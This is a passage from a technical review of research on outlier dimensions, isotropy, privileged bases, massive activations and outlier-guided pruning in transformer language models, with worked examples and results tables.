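|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
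| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 32.71 | 9.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 12.15 | 6.48 |

The counts after fine-tuning seem to include every dimension that qualified as an outlier in at least one of a model's 20 runs. Pythia-70M is listed with four outliers, yet none of its dimensions qualified in more than 70% of runs. BERT therefore may not have had all 62 of its outliers in any single run, but at least 60 of them were not outliers before fine-tuning.

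The claim of persistence is too strong for the Pythia models. Pythia-160M went from 35 outliers to 27, so at least eight of the original ones disappeared on every task. In Pythia-70M, no dimension was an outlier in more than 70% of runs, so neither of its two original outliers persisted consistently.

BERT and DistilBERT share their four most common outlier dimensions. Rudman and colleagues take this as a sign that outliers persist through model compression, but DistilBERT started training with weights copied from BERT, so the overlap is unsurprising.

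A dimension can also keep its high variance while the information in it changes. Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *How Does Fine-tuning Affect the Geometry of Embedding Space*, studied this with principal components, not single dimensions. They scored BERT by how well its similarity ratings for sentence pairs matched human ratings. In pre-trained BERT, removing the 12 components with the highest variance raised the score from 59.70 to 69.20. After fine-tuning, the same removal lowered it from 84.94 to 82.14. The top components had become useful for the task, but not indispensable. Removing the 700 components with the lowest variance instead gave a similar score, 82.93.

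Rudman and colleagues warn against generalizing from one model to others and criticize earlier work for drawing broad conclusions from BERT or RoBERTa alone. They note that their own study covers only small models and tasks with two answers. They still expect outliers to matter in larger models, because GPT-2's outliers persisted and most of the largest models are also decoders. But the three Pythia models are decoders too, and their outliers were the least consistent.

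### Can separating the classes create an outlier?

The link between variance and accuracy doesn't show that high variance helps a dimension carry a label. Carrying the label can itself raise the variance, as a simple calculation shows. (The calculation does not come from the paper.)

Suppose that the two classes are equally common. In one dimension, their values follow normal distributions with means +m and −m, each with variance 1. The overall mean is 0, and the total variance is the variance within the classes plus the variance between their means:

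total variance = 1 + m².

The best threshold is 0. A sentence from the upper class falls above it with probability Φ(m), the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. By symmetry, a sentence from the lower class falls below it with the same probability, so

accuracy = Φ(m).

At m = 0, the variance is 1 and the accuracy is 50%. At m = 1, they are 2 and 84.1%, and at m = 2 they are 5 and 97.7%. If the other dimensions have a variance of about 1, then at m = 2 this dimension is almost exactly at the outlier cutoff of five times the average variance. Fine-tuning could therefore create an outlier just by pushing the classes apart, which would raise variance and accuracy together.

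Fine-tuning pushes classes apart. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) tracked the distance from each label's examples to the nearest examples with a different label. On the four tasks where they could measure it, this distance tended to grow for every label. *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Language Models for Few-shot Intent Detection* (2022) reports that fine-tuning BERT to recognize what a user wants made its embeddings less isotropic on every dataset tested.

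The calculation is too simple to match the results exactly. An accuracy of 91.7%, like GPT-2's on SST-2, implies m ≈ 1.4 and a total variance of only about 2.9. But real errors don't have to be near the threshold. If 8% of sentences are deep inside the wrong cluster, moving the clusters further apart increases the variance but leaves accuracy at about 92%.

The main counter-evidence comes from GPT-2, whose largest outlier already had a variance of 619 before fine-tuning. Separating the classes therefore can't have created the outlier, though it may explain part of the later rise to 3,512. The outlier may originally have had another function. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) traces last-layer outliers in many models to the prediction of frequent words.

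Two other models fit the calculation poorly. In Pythia-160M, the highest variance fell during fine-tuning, yet the principal outlier still predicted the label fairly well. In BERT, the highest variance rose almost fifty-fold, yet the principal outlier predicted the label badly, which means that much of that variance must reflect something other than the label. The paper compares each dimension's accuracy only with its total variance after fine-tuning. Comparing accuracy with variance before fine-tuning, or with variance within each class, would help to separate these explanations.

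Rudman and colleagues say their findings help explain why I-STAR worked better when it rewarded anisotropy. The connection is loose, because I-STAR's penalty, like IsoScore, doesn't distinguish an outlier dimension from a high-variance mixture of dimensions.

### Reading a label is different from using it

The experiment shows that researchers can read the label from a single outlier dimension. It doesn't show whether the model's own classifier relies on that dimension, so it doesn't establish the abstract's claim that the dimension's value "drives downstream model decisions."

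Suppose dimensions 1 and 2 are both +1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, and the classifier uses only dimension 2. A threshold on dimension 1 classifies every review correctly, but changing dimension 1 doesn't affect the model's answer.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) studied a similar question in a recurrent network, a design that predates transformers, which they trained on 82 million Amazon reviews. A threshold on one of its 4,096 units classified movie reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for all the units together. When they fixed the unit at a positive or negative value, the model wrote reviews that mostly matched that sentiment, which is evidence that the unit affects what the model writes.

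Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, then trained new classifiers on the same network's output. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the source of SST-2, accuracy was 88.52% with the famous unit alone, 91.76% with all units and 91.87% with every unit except that one. A random set of 100 units usually gave higher accuracy than the famous unit alone. So the unit can influence generated text even though a classifier can be just as accurate without it. Their experiment does not show how much the original classifier relied on the unit, because they trained a new one after each deletion.

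Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, show what the missing intervention could look like. They found a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 and Pythia models that had not been fine-tuned. In a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, they took pairs of phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped their values along this direction in one layer. The swap reversed the model's answer 53.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. In a separate test, removing the sentiment direction eliminated 76% of the accuracy above chance. These results support the claim that the model uses the direction, but they are not evidence about any single outlier dimension, because the direction combines many dimensions.

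Studies of other models have also found that the information that can be decoded from a representation may differ from the information the model uses. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed linguistic properties from BERT's representations and found that how easily they could decode a property did not predict how much the model relied on it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, the count was easy to decode from the parts of the representation that correspond to objects, but changing those parts had no effect on the answer. The count was hard to decode from the corresponding parts in the middle layers, even though changing them could reverse the answer.

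High variance does not guarantee influence either. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports a case in which the eight directions with the most variance affected a model's output five times less than random directions. In Pythia and Qwen models, though, the high-variance directions were roughly the same as the important ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recommends selectively removing or changing the information in question and checking whether later computations change as expected.

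For GPT-2, researchers could replace the principal outlier with its average value in the last layer, keep the other 767 dimensions unchanged and rerun the model's own classifier. They could also swap the outlier's value between a positive review and a negative one and count how often the predicted label changes. Rudman and colleagues report neither experiment. The earlier ablations of BERT's outliers are not a substitute, because they disabled the dimensions in every layer at once and could have damaged much more than the model's ability to predict the label.

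The swap would be the more informative of these experiments, because removing the outlier might change nothing even if the classifier normally uses it, since other dimensions could provide the same answer. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) describes an attempt to erase the correct answer from models trained on sentence inference. Performance barely changed, possibly because the representations were so redundant that the method left enough information behind.

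## What does this work mean for interpreting language models?

Rudman and Eickhoff's two lines of work treat the coordinate axes differently. Rotating a model's representations doesn't change their IsoScore, but it can create or remove an outlier dimension.

Suppose one of 768 uncorrelated dimensions has a variance of 101 and the others have a variance of 1. That dimension has 89 times the average variance, and the IsoScore is about 0.09. Rotating the points so that the high-variance direction runs equally along all 768 axes gives every dimension a variance of 1 + 100/768, or about 1.13. There is then no outlier dimension, but the IsoScore is still about 0.09.

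The one-dimension test depends on the axes too. In the earlier example with class means of +2 and −2, a single threshold is right 97.7% of the time. After the same rotation, the means in each dimension are only 2/√768 (about 0.07) from zero, so a threshold on one dimension is right 52.9% of the time. A classifier that combines all the dimensions still scores 97.7%.

Engineers sometimes rotate representations. *Transformer Accelerator (TFA)* (2026) describes a chip that stores values as 8-bit integers, so a few very large values force it to round everything else coarsely. The designers use a rotation to spread these outliers over all dimensions and adjust the model's weights to match. Apart from rounding, the model's computation stays the same.

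### Why single coordinates may still matter

Outliers line up with single coordinates, which is puzzling if a model works equally well after a rotation. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated this in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. Because the layers do this through weight matrices that could absorb any rotation, a strong feature should spread over many coordinates. But in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 dimensions, a typical layer had 20 to 60 dimensions with extreme values. The model had a privileged basis, meaning its coordinate axes differed statistically from random directions.

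They measured kurtosis, which is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme values are more common. The kurtosis of the model's representations was far above 3, and a random rotation reduced it to almost exactly 3.

Elhage and colleagues then looked for the cause of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version unaffected by rotation didn't remove them. Rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which made rounding errors an unlikely explanation. Models they trained with random rotations between the residual stream and the layers learned as well as the original, although their residual streams had no privileged basis. That left Adam, the optimizer most developers use to train language models, as the most likely cause.

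Adam sets a separate step size for each weight. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (10, 1). Ordinary gradient descent takes a step proportional to (10, 1). Adam divides each number by its recent size, so its first step is proportional to (1, 1). If the axes were rotated so that one pointed along the gradient, Adam's first step would follow the gradient exactly. The direction of Adam's steps therefore depends on the choice of axes.

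*Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream* (Caples and Neuhaus, 2024) tested this on a 12-million-parameter model of children's stories. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and momentum, even though SGD took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast in a small GPT-2, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam and about 3 for SGD. It also introduced OrthoAdam, which calculates Adam's step sizes in a rotated basis and removed the outliers without hurting performance. These experiments are strong evidence that Adam causes the alignment with coordinates.

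Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier dimensions are an artifact of the optimizer and correspond to no meaningful feature, because the same dimensions are large whatever the input. Even if they arose by accident, they could still serve a function, because the rest of the model trains alongside them and can come to depend on them.

Ordinary coordinates also seem to be slightly special. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied 12 models from six families. They matched each dimension in one model with the most correlated dimension in another. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The difference was small but appeared in every pair of models. The best rotation they found did much better than the original axes.

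*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that nine separately trained Pythia-70M models differ, to a first approximation, by random rotations. A tool for extracting features from one model failed on the others until the researchers rotated the representations. This is compatible with coordinates having a correlation advantage of only 0.02 over random directions, since a coordinate can be slightly more meaningful without being a reliable unit of interpretation.

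### What outliers do in larger models

The main test in larger models is *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, in which Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined eight pre-trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They gave each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages of 100 words and had it predict the first token of the next word.

They defined an outlier dimension as one whose median value is among the most extreme 1% of all values in its layer. This criterion depends on size, not variance, so a dimension with a large constant value could qualify, although it could never be an outlier in Rudman and Eickhoff's sense.

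The table shows next-token accuracy, in percent, after they zeroed either the last layer's outlier dimensions or all its other dimensions.

| Model | Outliers | Full model | Without outliers | Only outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6 | 41.9 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 49.2 | 41.8 | 1.2 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 24 | 52.1 | 41.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9 | 32.2 | 1.3 |
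| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7 | 42.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4 | 48.0 | 0.1 |
| StableLM-12B | 23 | 49.4 | 30.2 | 0.0 |

Zeroing as many random dimensions as there are outliers never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 points. With only its 36 outliers, Pythia-12B predicted 195 different tokens, and it predicted "the" for 15,272 of the 50,000 passages. Without the outliers, it predicted 11,116 different tokens, compared with 7,504 for the full model. Macocco and colleagues conclude that outliers in most of these models push predictions toward frequent words. Favoring frequent words is a sensible default, since "the" and "a" alone are the right answer for 7.5% of the passages.

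To predict a token, a model gives every token t in its vocabulary a score:

score(t) = h₁u₁(t) + … + h_d u_d(t).

Here hᵢ is the value of dimension i in the last layer, and uᵢ(t) is the weight that token t gives to that dimension. The outliers' contribution to the score is the sum of their terms. In Pythia-12B, the outliers add about 5 to the score of "the", even when the model correctly predicts "States". In those cases, the other 5,084 dimensions outweigh the outliers' contribution. For example, if the outliers add 5 to "the" and 1 to "States", the other dimensions must favor "States" by more than 4.

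In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, the outliers' contributions almost cancel out, which fits the tiny effect of removing them. StableLM-12B is harder to explain. Removing its outliers lowered its accuracy by 19 points but made its predictions less varied, so the outliers probably have some other function.

After 500 training steps, Pythia-12B had only one outlier but already predicted frequent words like "the" and "and" too often. Many outliers appeared at around 3,000 to 4,000 steps, which is also when removing them began to lower accuracy.

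Setting a dimension to zero removes its average value as well as its variation. If the outliers act almost like constants, as Macocco and colleagues argue, replacing each one with its average might change little. The experiment therefore supports a role for large average values but doesn't establish that high variance matters.

An outlier dimension can help a model predict frequent words before fine-tuning and help it perform a different task afterward. For example, if the dimension averages 100 and "the" has a weight of 0.05 for it, the dimension adds about 5 to the score of "the". Fine-tuning on movie reviews might then move its value to 105 for positive reviews and 95 for negative ones. The dimension would still add 5.25 or 4.75 to the score of "the", but a threshold at 100 would separate the reviews perfectly. The new classifier also has its own weights, so it can use the dimension without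 predicting any words.

Studies of larger models suggest that outliers often keep their positions during fine-tuning. *Quaff* (2025) reports that a fixed 5% of the dimensions, chosen in advance, covered more than 90% of the outliers that appeared while a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model trained. Macocco and colleagues did not track their outliers through fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether those dimensions keep their frequency role.

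### Massive activations

Outlier dimensions, as Macocco and colleagues define them, have large values for most inputs. Massive activations are a related phenomenon in which even larger values appear on only a few tokens, often the first one in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early layers create massive activations and late layers cancel them out. In the layers between, they help produce attention sinks, which are tokens that attract a lot of attention regardless of their meaning. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such extreme values also remain largely unchanged after fine-tuning.

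In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that dimension 1423 of Qwen3-235B-A22B has both a massive activation on the first token and unusually large values on most other tokens. They call the large values that persist across tokens residual sinks, and argue that these mainly serve to rescale the other dimensions.

The mechanism depends on RMSNorm, a step that divides a representation by the root mean square of its values. If 100 dimensions all have the value 1, RMSNorm leaves them unchanged. If one of them rises to 100, the root mean square is about 10, so the other 99 shrink to about 0.1. The model can then almost erase the outlier by multiplying it by a small learned weight. In one example, this weight was 0.006, compared with about 1 for other dimensions.

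A model can depend on its outliers even though a different design or optimizer would have made them unnecessary. When Qiu and colleagues capped all values at 100 while training a 2-billion-parameter model, training failed. But when they added a learned gate that could do the rescaling directly, the outliers shrank and the loss fell slightly. The OrthoAdam optimizer also avoided outliers without hurting performance.

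This account differs from Macocco and colleagues' explanation, in which outliers directly raise the scores of frequent words. Both could be right, since most of the last-layer outliers they found were not outliers in earlier layers.

### Practical lessons

Before interpreting a similarity score, researchers should check whether a few dimensions account for most of it. Standardizing the dimensions can help, but it doesn't solve every problem. In *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*, Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) warn that Euclidean and cosine distances can also produce misleading hubs, which are points that are among the nearest neighbors of many others.

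Correcting a similarity score is different from deleting outlier dimensions from the model. The losses in six of the eight models above show that outliers are often not noise. *On the Analysis and Distillation of Emergent Outlier Properties* (2025) reports that outlier dimensions contribute more than others to performance on tasks the model wasn't specifically trained for. Giving them extra weight also helped when the researchers trained small models to imitate larger ones.

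Ignoring a direction because it has low variance is also risky. In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, Guda (2026) examined 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters and found that the direction that determines the predicted token's score was nearly perpendicular to the directions with the most variance. Intervening on the remaining low-variance directions also affected what the models wrote.

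Researchers who claim that a particular coordinate is special should repeat the test after a random rotation. This control would make Rudman and colleagues' one-dimension test more informative by showing how well an arbitrary direction separates the classes.

Findings also need checking in each model family. Puccetti and colleagues noticed that BERT tended to predict more frequent words after they removed its outliers, the opposite of what happened in Pythia-12B. The two groups defined outliers differently, which may explain part of the difference. An earlier explanation of massive activations assumed that one of the model's nonlinear functions passes the relevant values on almost unchanged. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this assumption in six models and found that it roughly held in only one.

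Rudman and Eickhoff think isotropy is desirable in theory for interpretability, but hard to impose without losing performance. In their I-STAR experiments, rewarding isotropy was never the best setting. Isotropy would prevent a few directions from dominating comparisons, but it wouldn't make single coordinates easier to interpret. The covariance matrix of isotropic representations is the same after any rotation, so it can't be used to choose which axes to examine.

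OrthoAdam produces low kurtosis, which means that few coordinates have extreme values. But most of the variance could still lie along a single direction that mixes hundreds of coordinates, so OrthoAdam's success doesn't show that isotropy is harmless.

### From outliers to pruning

Rudman and Eickhoff continued to study differences between dimensions in work on pruning, which shrinks a model by removing weights. *TRIM* (Beck, Rudman and Eickhoff, 2025) gives each row of a weight matrix its own pruning rate. Each row computes one output dimension, which is a single number in the result. TRIM sets the rates in four steps.

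1. Prune every row at the same rate.
2. Run sample text through the layer and compare each row's output with its original output.
3. Raise the rate for rows whose output changed little and lower it for the others, keeping the average fixed.
4. Repeat, and keep the set of rates that best preserves the layer's output.

Beck and colleagues added TRIM to two existing pruning methods and tested it on nine models. It lowered perplexity in 34 of 36 comparisons. The largest gains came when removing 80% of the weights had already badly damaged the models. At that level, TRIM lowered Qwen2.5-14B's perplexity from 348 to 181, compared with 5.29 for the unpruned model. With 70% of the weights removed and the same base method, it lowered perplexity from 36.5 to 33.2. Average accuracy on other tasks rose by only 0.4 to 1.1 points.

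Beck and colleagues cite the 2023 study of outlier dimensions as evidence that language models have unusual activations, but they use "outlier" differently, to mean a single weight whose importance score (its size multiplied by the size of its inputs) is far above the layer's average. When they removed 90% of the weights in the 10% of rows with the most outliers, the perplexity of LLaMA-2-7B rose from 5.47 to 255, compared with 7.27 when they removed the same share of weights from random rows. For Qwen2.5-14B, it rose from 5.29 to 26.2, compared with 7.70 for random rows.

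This procedure kept the outlier weights, so the damage came from losing the less prominent weights around them. Reversing step 3, so that TRIM protects the rows that already survive pruning well, worked better about 40% of the time in LLaMA models and 10% of the time in the others. Beck and colleagues link this difference to LLaMA's stronger concentration of outliers. These results show that some rows matter much more than others, but they don't test whether high-variance dimensions carry task knowledge.

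Rudman also lists a 2025 Tübingen master's thesis on using outliers to guide fine-tuning, written by Selina Uecker with Rudman and Eickhoff as co-authors. Other joint projects use pruning to search for circuits, the parts of a model that together perform a particular task.
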